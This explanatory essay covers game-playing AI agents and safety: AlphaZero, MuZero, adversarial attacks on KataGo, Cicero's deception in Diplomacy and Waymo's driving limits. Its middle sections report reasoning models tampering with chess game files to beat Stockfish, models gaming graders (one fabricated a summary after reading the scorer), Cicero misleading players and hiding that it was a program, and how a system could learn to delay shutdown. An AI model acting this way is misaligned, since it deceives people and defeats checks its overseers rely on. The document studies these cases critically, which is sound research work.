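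Self-play supplies the training data. The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. AlphaZero plays both sides and records three things for each position: the position itself, the share of visits that each move received, and the eventual result of the game. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

Here z is the actual result and v is the network's predicted value, so the first term shrinks as the predictions improve. For each move, π is its share of the visits and p is the network's probability, so the second term shrinks as the probabilities approach the visit shares. The network therefore learns to predict, without searching, which moves a search of 800 simulations would favor. The improved network strengthens the next search, which then provides better training examples, and the process uses no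 human games.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and Elmo, a champion shogi program. Each program had one minute per move.

| Game | Self-play games in training | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
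| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. The Go result is less impressive than it looks, because the AlphaGo Zero it beat had trained for only three days, and DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for much longer. Still, AlphaZero's network let it ignore most continuations, and it beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

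*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. "General" here describes the learning method, and each trained player is very narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't take a Go board as input.

### How MuZero learns the model it plans with

AlphaZero's search relies on a perfect simulator. When the search tries a knight move, ordinary software containing the rules of chess computes the resulting position. Most activities outside board games have no such simulator, which has kept planning programs out of areas such as robotics and industrial control. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the simulator from experience.

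MuZero has three learned parts. The representation function turns what the program observes, such as a board or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search is much like AlphaZero's, except that each step down the tree uses the dynamics function instead of the rules of the game.

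To train the three parts together, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has already played, encodes the first position, and runs the next five actions from that game through the dynamics function one at a time. At each step it compares its predictions with the actual reward, the search's visit shares, and either the game's final result or a later estimate of it. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and moves, so it doesn't need to look like a board or contain enough information to redraw one. MuZero is given a list of legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions it predicts during search.

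With this learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero on 57 video games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. Its median score was 2,041 per cent of the human testers' level, compared with 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the previous best program. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games.

Planning helped more in some games than in others. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, though it had trained with only about a tenth of a second. In the Atari games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for those games. MuZero played them well even with a single simulation, which means taking the network's initial choice of move. Search still mattered during training, since a version trained on *Ms. Pac-Man*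 without it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### In what sense these programs are agents

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, present AlphaZero as the archetype of an agent that chooses actions by their consequences. They judge agency by behaviour alone, so calling a chess program an agent does not require assuming that it "wants" to win.

AlphaZero's play fits this description easily. When an opponent blocks one plan, AlphaZero switches to another plan for winning, and a strong opponent resists about as much as the game allows. Unlike AlphaFold, AlphaZero pursues its goal while the program runs as well as in training. Before every move, its search compares possible futures by their estimated result.

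But AlphaZero pursues its goal only within the game. To plan around being switched off, a program would need a way to represent that event, an action that makes it less likely, and a loss of reward when it happens. AlphaZero has none of these. Its states are arrangements of pieces, so its search considers only board positions, none of which represents a shutdown. Its actions are moves, and its only reward is the result of the game. If it is switched off in the middle of a game, there is no result to learn from.

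Greater skill would not change this, because a stronger AlphaZero would only evaluate the same kind of position more accurately. In DeepMind's matches, for example, a rule outside the search made AlphaZero resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 5 per cent. The search does not consider resigning, so the program could neither choose to resign nor plan to avoid it.

MuZero slightly weakens the argument. Its hidden state can represent any information in its observations that helps to predict reward. In Go or *Ms. Pac-Man*, those observations contain nothing about its operators. But if engineers trained a similar system that could observe preparations for a shutdown, would lose reward if it were shut down and could act to delay the shutdown, it might learn to do so. The protection comes from what the system can observe, what it can do and what it is rewarded for, and engineers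 can change all three without changing the algorithm.

Some people would object to calling either program an agent because they think a player that cannot set its own goals is only a tool, however well it plays. DeepMind's engineers decided that AlphaZero should play chess and that winning should count as success, and people decide when each game starts. The program can't doubt that winning is worthwhile or take up another activity. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees despite open windows and cold nights, but hardly anyone calls it an agent in a serious sense.

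The objection is right that humans are in charge, and that is a large part of why AlphaZero is easy to control. But a system can act as an agent in pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. A barrister gets the goal of winning a case from a client and still has to choose arguments, anticipate replies and adapt when a witness says something unexpected. Agency comes in degrees, and the thermostat is a fair comparison for the bottom of the scale, but unlike AlphaZero it doesn't compare possible futures before it acts.

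The two sides agree about how AlphaZero works and disagree mostly about what "agent" means. The definition still affects safety claims. If AlphaZero is an agent, it counts against the claim that every agent is dangerous. If only systems that set their own goals are agents, AlphaZero is not a counterexample. But the claim then no longer covers systems that work hard towards goals someone else has given them, which include many of the systems that worry researchers.

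### Superhuman play with simple mistakes

The match results above are averages over ordinary games, and they can hide serious weaknesses. The best evidence comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to defeat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

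The researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could not inspect or alter KataGo's weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

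The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules for computer Go, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Because this could seem a technicality, Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The rule made the attack useless, and they then trained another attacker.

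The new attacker found a deeper weakness. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to rescue its stones, but its network misjudges ring-shaped groups and typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game. Often the estimate collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can remain confident for many moves after the game is irreversibly lost.

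The attacker is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses to human amateurs, who have no hope of beating KataGo themselves. People can also copy its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

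KataGo's developer responded by having the program practise from positions that contained such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. The third replaced KataGo's neural network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. All three defences helped against existing attacks but failed against newly trained attackers.

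| Defender | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo after practice on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo after practice on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer-based player | 65,536 | 78% |

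The figures for one million and ten million simulations are rough, because each comes from only 50 games. They are still striking, because at ten million simulations KataGo takes over an hour per move on a good home computer and is far stronger than any human. More search and more training both made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the defender from the nine-round experiment in 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations per move, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. An attacker using this trick won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations against the December 2023 version.

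The transformer-based player was also vulnerable to the rings, so the original type of network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never see positions that both players would misjudge. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) gives this some support from two much simpler games, in which a computer can calculate perfect play. The standard AlphaZero method failed badly because early errors in self-play corrupted the examples used in later training. It succeeded when the network received an extra training signal tied to the pattern behind perfect play. These results may not carry over to Go, but they are consistent with what happened to KataGo.

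KataGo's losses are failures of competence. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it will, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. A program that rates its winning chances at 99 per cent while its stones are doomed is making a mistake. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent most severe mistakes when there is no adversary. KataGo shows how much an adversary matters. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness before an opponent trained to look for it.

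High capability at a task is therefore weak evidence that a system will perform it reliably when somebody is trying to make it fail. A failure in Go means a lost game, but Wang and colleagues point out that similar failures in automated trading or driverless vehicles could have dire consequences.

### When general models play chess

In a 2025 experiment, the AI safety organisation Palisade Research told general-purpose language models to beat Stockfish, a program that plays chess far better than any of them. According to Fortune (2025), the models played black and entered their moves through a shell, a text interface for running programs and changing files on a computer. The researchers also gave them a space for written reasoning, so that people could read how a model arrived at its next step.

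Some of the models tampered with the game by overwriting the files that recorded the position or by running Stockfish to choose their own moves. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did this without any suggestion from the researchers. Both are reasoning models, which are language models that developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier, 2025) reports that o1-preview, while losing one game, wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tampered only after a hint that normal play would not work.

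*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) says the study found that reasoning models, which by then included OpenAI's o3, tampered by default in a substantial fraction of trials. But the technology site BGR reports that o1 and o3-mini, both released after o1-preview, did not try to hack the game on their own. It also reports that o1-preview tampered more often in early runs, which Palisade excluded from its results after the model's behaviour changed, apparently because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. A tampering rate from this experiment therefore applies only to one version of a model at one time.

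The models were told to win, could not do so by honest play, and had another route through the shell. Mao calls cheating "close to the rational move given the stated goal". It is fair to argue from this, and from the fact that the experiment harmed nobody, that the models did nothing wrong. But following only the stated goal is also the problem, because people often leave out limits they consider obvious, and a system that treats anything not forbidden as allowed will sometimes do what nobody wanted.

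Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that the experiment is also a single, artificial situation. They looked in eight other settings for specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task in a way that its developers or users did not intend. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

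Every leading model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least. In all four pairs of openly available models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. Telling models not to exploit a weakness, or letting them give up on an impossible task, reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it. The behaviour seen in chess therefore also occurs in other tasks, and the training that makes these models better at solving problems seems to contribute to it.

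### Whether capability and goal pursuit are enough for danger

AlphaZero plays better than any human and pursues victory more consistently than any language model in Palisade's experiment, but it has no way to interfere with the people who run it. For loss of control, it is therefore a counterexample to the familiar argument that an extremely capable system that pursues a goal is dangerous because it will remove any obstacle to that goal.

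Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that by capability they meant the ability to get results in the world at large, which AlphaZero lacks. But a system must also be general to have that ability, so the argument depends on generality as a third property, even though it is stated in terms of only two.

AlphaZero and o1-preview, one of the models Palisade tested, had the same goal, to win a game of chess, and AlphaZero was much better at it. But o1-preview had the knowledge and access needed to tamper with the game, and AlphaZero had neither. o1-preview had learned enough about computers to recognise that a file stored the position and that changing the file would change the game, and the shell gave it access to that file. With an interface that accepted only legal moves, it would have known just as much about files but had none to change. AlphaZero could not have tampered even if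 it had been connected to a shell, because it would have had no input that represented a file and no action that edited one.

The two systems also differ in their training and in how they receive their goal, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. o1 and o3-mini did not try to tamper, so having the goal, knowledge and access does not guarantee tampering. Training and safeguards evidently affect what a general model does with such opportunities.

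A narrow system can still exploit a badly specified goal. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that reinforcement learning systems commonly find unintended ways to maximise a flawed reward during training. A narrow player that discovers a bug in a video game, for example, may use it repeatedly to collect points. Its exploits stay within the game, whereas a general model with shell access can also act on the computer that runs the game.

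AlphaZero's record is much less reassuring about accidents and misuse involving other narrow agents, because the stakes in board games are low. A lost game of Go hurts nobody, and the worst common misuse of a chess program is probably cheating in a tournament. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that MuZero's learned model would allow planning in real-world settings that have no perfect simulator. A robot that planned this way might be as narrow as AlphaZero and as unable to plan around its off switch, but a blind spot like KataGo's could injure someone nearby.

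A developer can therefore support a claim that a narrow agent is safe by listing what the system can observe, which actions it can take and what it is rewarded for. For chess, the list is short, and the only person on it is the opponent, whom the program can affect only by moving pieces. In some other games, a program can affect people in more ways. Cicero, which was built to play Diplomacy, plans its moves and also sends messages to its human opponents.

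## Cicero: a Diplomacy player that negotiates and misleads

Cicero, a program that Meta's AI researchers introduced in 2022, plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with its human opponents in ordinary English. Like AlphaZero, it tries to win a single game, but it does so partly by influencing what people believe and do. This makes it a harder test of the claim that narrow systems are safe.

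### How Diplomacy works

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules. Seven players command the armies and fleets of Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of 75 regions. Supply centres are located in 34 regions, and a player who controls 18 of these centres wins outright. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. When two equally supported units try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so a player without allies makes little progress.

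Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who may propose moves, form alliances, pass on gossip or lie. No agreement is binding. All the players then submit their orders at the same time, so they learn whether others have kept their promises only after everyone has moved.

AlphaZero's method of learning only from games against itself does not carry over to Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play can in principle produce an unbeatable strategy when two players have directly opposed interests. But when players also need to cooperate, a program trained this way may settle on habits that no human ally would understand. One such program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans, even when the game involved no talking.

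### How Cicero plans its moves and writes its messages

Cicero combines a planner with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers had records of 125,261 online games. About 40,000 of these games included conversations, with nearly 13 million messages in total.

Cicero's planning starts with a neural network, trained to imitate human players, that uses the board and the conversations to assign probabilities to the orders each player might submit. If England has just agreed to leave the English Channel, the network raises the probability that England will leave. Imitation alone gives too much weight to friendly messages, because they often come before friendly moves in the training data, but a player with much to gain from an attack may send them too.

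The planner corrects for this by assuming that players want a high score but also behave roughly as humans usually do. For each player, it looks for the strategy π that maximises

u(π) − λD(π, τ)

where:

- u(π) is the player's expected score, given what the others are likely to do;
- τ is the strategy that the imitation network predicts;
- D measures how far π departs from τ (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities);
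- λ sets the penalty for departing from human-like play.

If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best π gives each action a probability proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected score. Suppose the imitation network gives England an 80 per cent chance of keeping a promise and a 20 per cent chance of attacking. Keeping the promise has an expected score of 0.20, on a scale where all seven players share one point, and attacking has an expected score of 0.25. The planner then puts the chance of an attack at 29 per cent if λ is 0.1, and at 57 per cent if λ is 0.03. Cicero therefore estimates what a player will do from both the conversation and the player's interests, without ever having to decide whether a message is a lie. It repeats the calculation as its predictions for the other players change.

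Cicero chooses its own orders by a similar rule, but with λ at 0.003, so its conversations limit its choice of orders very little. If the imitation network gives an 80 per cent chance to the orders that keep Cicero's promise and 20 per cent to an attack, Cicero attacks if doing so raises its expected score by more than about 0.004, compared with an average player's score of 0.143. Bakhtin and colleagues chose the low value so that Cicero could depart from typical human play when that play was poor.

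The plan then becomes an "intent", a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's orders are the ones it currently plans to carry out. For the recipient, it picks whichever reasonably likely move would help Cicero most. The language model then turns the intent into a message. If Cicero, playing Italy, plans to enter Bulgaria with Austrian support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

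To teach the model this connection, the researchers used another network to label each message in the training data with the orders it seemed to imply. Lies by human players would have made the labels less accurate, so the researchers removed the most suspicious 5 per cent of turns from that network's training data, based on an estimate of how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

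Finally, several filters check the message. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and another test rejects messages that contradict the intent. A further filter estimates how a message would change the recipient's behaviour and rejects some messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, such as one telling a neighbour which territory Cicero is about to attack. Cicero recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest plan when the turn ends.

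### Forty games against people

Meta entered Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

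The website warned users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but the researchers told Cicero's opponents that they had played against a program only after the study was over. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. Negotiation lasted only five minutes a turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes pass as human ones, so Cicero might have found it harder to pass as human in longer games.

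### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, went further and called it "designed to never intentionally backstab", but added that "sometimes it changes its mind", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*. Both descriptions are based on the fact that Cicero writes its messages from the move it actually plans to make.

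Park, Goldstein and colleagues used Meta's own game records to reach the opposite conclusion in *AI Deception* (2023), a survey published in *Patterns* in 2024. In one game, Cicero was playing France and agreed with England to keep troops out of a zone between them. It soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England.

Cicero's design allows it to betray another player without ever sending a false message. Suppose that Cicero, playing France, plans to keep its fleet out of the Channel and tells England so. The message is honest when Cicero sends it because it matches the plan. Germany then offers to support an attack on England. Cicero recomputes its plan, and German support makes attacking worth more than keeping the promise, so Cicero attacks at the end of the turn. The design doesn't require Cicero to warn England, and the filter that protects Cicero's expected score tends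 to block such a warning, so England is still relying on the promise when it chooses its moves.

Lewis's remark about Cicero changing its mind could explain that sequence, but not another exchange from the same game. Cicero, still playing France, first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if any power entered the North Sea. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that the attack could begin. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the promise after planning the invasion. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

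Two features of the design may explain how a program that writes from its real plans could send such a message. Brown and colleagues report that, to save time, a separate machine handled the conversation with each opponent, and that Cicero planned carefully only for the current turn. For later turns, the intent came from a network that imitated what humans would probably say next in that conversation. A promise to defend England if somebody invades is about a future event, so Cicero's actual plan may have had little effect on it. In a friendly conversation with England, imitation would tend to produce a friendly promise. I am inferring this from the design, and something else may have happened in that game.

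If the inference is right, "premeditated" suggests more foresight than Cicero had. Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions and did not model how messages would affect its relationships over the game. But Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and deliberately leave open whether the system has beliefs or intentions. By that definition, it doesn't matter whether any part of Cicero represented a plot, because England acted on a false belief and Cicero gained from it.

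Other false statements had nothing to do with plans. When Meta's systems failed for ten minutes and a player asked where Cicero had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Brown and colleagues had noticed that the language model tended to make up details about its personal life because human players chat about theirs. They had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The girlfriend was probably another such detail, but the reply still helped conceal that the player was talking to a program, as did the researchers' decision not to tell the player.

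Meta did not contest the findings about deception, according to AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024). Meta replied that Cicero was purely a research project, that the models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", and that it had no plans to use the work in products.

### How much the talking helped

Park and colleagues chose striking examples, so their survey does not show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), using 24 new games in which humans took 69 places and copies of Cicero took the other 99. The humans knew that programs were playing. They recorded their planned moves before negotiating and marked any message, sent or received, that they considered a lie.

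A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero held 59 per cent of the places, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled. It also finished with more supply centres on average than humans did when playing each of the seven countries. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 centres, while humans averaged 1.0.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero to see whether this strength came from tactics or from communication. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were either normal, restricted to game actions, or picked at random from old games. The best kind of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, which could be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

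This is good evidence that Cicero's tactics would make it strong even without skilful conversation. It is weaker evidence about the value of talking to people, because every listener was another Cicero. Brown and colleagues had already found that talking more to a copy of Cicero made almost no difference, whereas silent programs did badly against simpler ones that imitated humans. They also found that Cicero coordinated better with human players after negotiating than it would have with the orders it had planned beforehand. Conversation therefore probably helped Cicero get people to cooperate, though much less than its tactics helped it win.

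Wongkamjan and colleagues then used software to compare messages with moves in the human games. It counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move and did not make it, and a successful persuasion when a player dropped a planned move for one that someone else had suggested.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
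| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke commitments about half as often as humans did with each other. But players suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other humans. These suspicions were unreliable, because the players correctly identified only five lies among 2,276 messages between humans.

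These figures support Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest, at least by the standards of Diplomacy players. But only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten of those experts found. It checked promises about particular moves, so it could not detect a false offer of alliance, which is close to what England received in the North Sea case. A player can also break few promises and still deceive seriously, because one well-timed lie can decide a game.

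### Whether Cicero is narrow

Cicero performs only one task competently, which is playing Diplomacy. Someone could argue that it isn't narrow, because its language model learned from internet text before it learned from Diplomacy games and can produce sentences about other subjects, as when it told a player it was on the phone with its girlfriend. But its planner evaluates only Diplomacy positions, its intents contain only Diplomacy orders, and its filters remove much of the off-topic talk. It would have no way to work out which of two holiday plans was better.

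Unlike most narrow systems, Cicero acts partly by writing to people. It can ask for help, make promises and give reasons, and it persuaded people to change their planned moves in about one attempt in nine. A list of what Cicero can observe, do and gain would be much longer for the conversation than for the board.

### General language models at the same board

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation, without further training. Even models with 24 billion weights could play complete games, though larger models did better. Cicero's language model was only about a ninth the size of the 24-billion-weight models, but Cicero needed a large collection of human games and a purpose-built planner to reach its level of play.

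*SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested general models, including GPT-4o and o1, and ran each arrangement of players with and without negotiation. This helps separate skill on the board from skill in conversation, a distinction Wongkamjan and colleagues also drew for Cicero. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to sort messages by negotiating tactic, and examines how the tactics relate to success and how much models and humans differ in using them.

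These results do not fairly rank general models against Cicero. Cicero scored 25.8 per cent in league games against people, which is not comparable to a score against other programs. The general models in these studies are also considerably weaker than those of late 2026, so the results probably understate how well a general model could play Diplomacy now.

The comparison is more useful for seeing where deception can spread. A general model that negotiates well in Diplomacy can use the same skill to write a sales pitch or a fraudulent email, and its user only needs to change the instructions. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* cites earlier work in which prompts alone shifted language models from cooperative to adversarial negotiation. Engineers would have to build a new planner and collect new training data to make Cicero negotiate about money. Cicero's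 narrowness limits where it can mislead people, but it can still mislead them in Diplomacy.

### Deception without generality

Deception does not require language. Park and colleagues describe how AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, sent troops to one area as a distraction while preparing an attack elsewhere. The poker program Pluribus bluffed human players into folding. Both systems were narrow, and both gained when an opponent believed something false. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as their paper, attributes deception to a combination of capability, incentive and a trigger in the environment, none of which is generality. The survey calls deception inevitable when these are present. That seems overstated for Cicero, which had a strong incentive to deceive but broke fewer commitments than its human opponents.

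The strongest reason not to worry about any of these systems is that their games permit deception. Diplomacy players expect betrayal, and many enjoy it. Someone who believes a false promise may lose a supply centre and perhaps an evening's play, but this is no more a social harm than bluffing in poker. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who studied Cicero's deception more closely than most, concluded that its abilities do not pose a significant risk to society.

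That is a convincing defence of Cicero's broken promises about moves. It is less convincing for the invented girlfriend, because agreeing to play Diplomacy does not obviously mean agreeing to be misled about whether one's opponent is human. The defence also depends on Diplomacy's rules, which make lying acceptable. A narrow program that negotiated rents or sold insurance could mislead people who had accepted no such rules. *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, an article in The Conversation by two of the survey's authors, argues that abilities developed for games can contribute to deceptive products. Brown and colleagues acknowledged a similar risk, giving the example of a system that defrauds the person it is talking to. Meta has no plans for such a product, but it has published Cicero's code.

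Cicero is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a narrow system cannot manipulate people. It also shows that developers who want an honest negotiator can fail to get one even after filtering their data and tying messages to plans, because a system that is honest about its current move may still be dishonest about what it will do later. Cicero is not an example of serious harm, and it does not show how often narrow systems outside games would deceive.

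The evidence is even weaker for loss of control. Cicero could mislead only its opponents in a game, and only to a modest degree. Its planner, like AlphaZero's, had no way to represent a shutdown or the engineers who ran it.

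## Driverless cars: autonomous action within set conditions

A driverless car pursues a goal, as AlphaZero and Cicero do, but on public roads, where a mistake can injure someone. It is also the closest real system to the superhuman car whose loss-of-control risk Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judged negligible in the Singapore document. The best evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities.

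### How the car drives

The software repeats a loop of four stages many times a second: perception, prediction, planning and control.

Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene. Cameras supply colour and detail, radar measures speed, and lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Neural networks combine the readings into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. The software then places these objects on a detailed map that the company made beforehand.

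The prediction software estimates what each road user will do over the next few seconds. A cyclist approaching a parked van might brake or swing out around it, and the software gives each possibility a probability.

Planning compares paths the car could take. A simple planner assigns penalties to collisions, broken traffic rules, delay and discomfort, and picks the path with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the cyclist has a 10 per cent chance of swinging out. Overtaking has a penalty of 1 if the cyclist goes straight and 1,000 if not, so its expected penalty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 100.9. Waiting has a penalty of 10 in either case, so the car waits. If the prediction network's estimate had been 0.5 per cent, overtaking would have had an expected penalty of about 6, and the car would have overtaken. These numbers are invented and real planners are much more elaborate, but a wrong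 prediction can likewise change a real car's behaviour without changing its goals.

Control converts the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking. The sensors then detect the results, and the loop repeats. This feedback, which AlphaFold lacks, lets the car work towards a destination for a whole trip and change its route when a lane closes. The car is therefore an agent in the sense used here.

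### Automation levels and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The table combines the summary by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel with the explanations in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives |
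|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The human does everything |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The human drives, with help from one automated function |
| 2 | Partial automation | The car combines several functions, but the human must stay alert and ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The car drives under certain conditions, and a human in the driver's seat must take over on request |
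| 4 | High automation | The car drives under certain conditions and needs no human to take over |
| 5 | Full automation | The car drives under all conditions |

Drivers can buy Level 2 systems such as Ford's BlueCruise. Level 3 cars are very rare, Waymo's are Level 4, and nobody has built a Level 5 car.

The "certain conditions" make up the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which the company designed the system to work. Part of the domain is geographic. A map on file with the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, shows the parts of northern California where Waymo may operate, including an area the state approved in November 2025. Other limits, such as how much rain the car can handle, depend on conditions that can change during a trip.

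The levels measure autonomy, because they depend on how much a human still has to do. They do not measure capability, so a Level 4 car could drive worse than a Level 2 car with a careful owner. Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 increases generality, since neither level needs a human driver and they differ only in the range of conditions the car can drive in.

### When a trip leaves the domain

Suppose a car is driving a passenger across a city when a storm floods the road ahead. The car first has to detect the flood. It may receive a weather warning, or its sensors may pick up a smooth, reflective surface where the map shows a road. Depth is harder to judge, because a puddle and a flooded underpass can look alike from above. In fog, the car has to detect when its sensors can't see far enough ahead for it to stop safely at its current speed. At 40 miles per hour, a car that takes half a second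 to react and then brakes firmly needs roughly 40 metres to stop, so it must slow down if it can't reliably see that far.

The car then needs a fallback, a way to deal with the problem without a human driver. It might turn round and take another route. If it can't safely continue, it has to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A good stop would be in a side street or a parking space, with the hazard lights on. Stopping in a fast lane would leave the passenger in the path of other traffic, so the car has to choose where to stop.

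In April 2026, an empty Waymo on a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. This is Waymo's account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car was in San Antonio, and nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web (2026). Detection had worked, at least in part, but the planner slowed the car when it should have stopped it.

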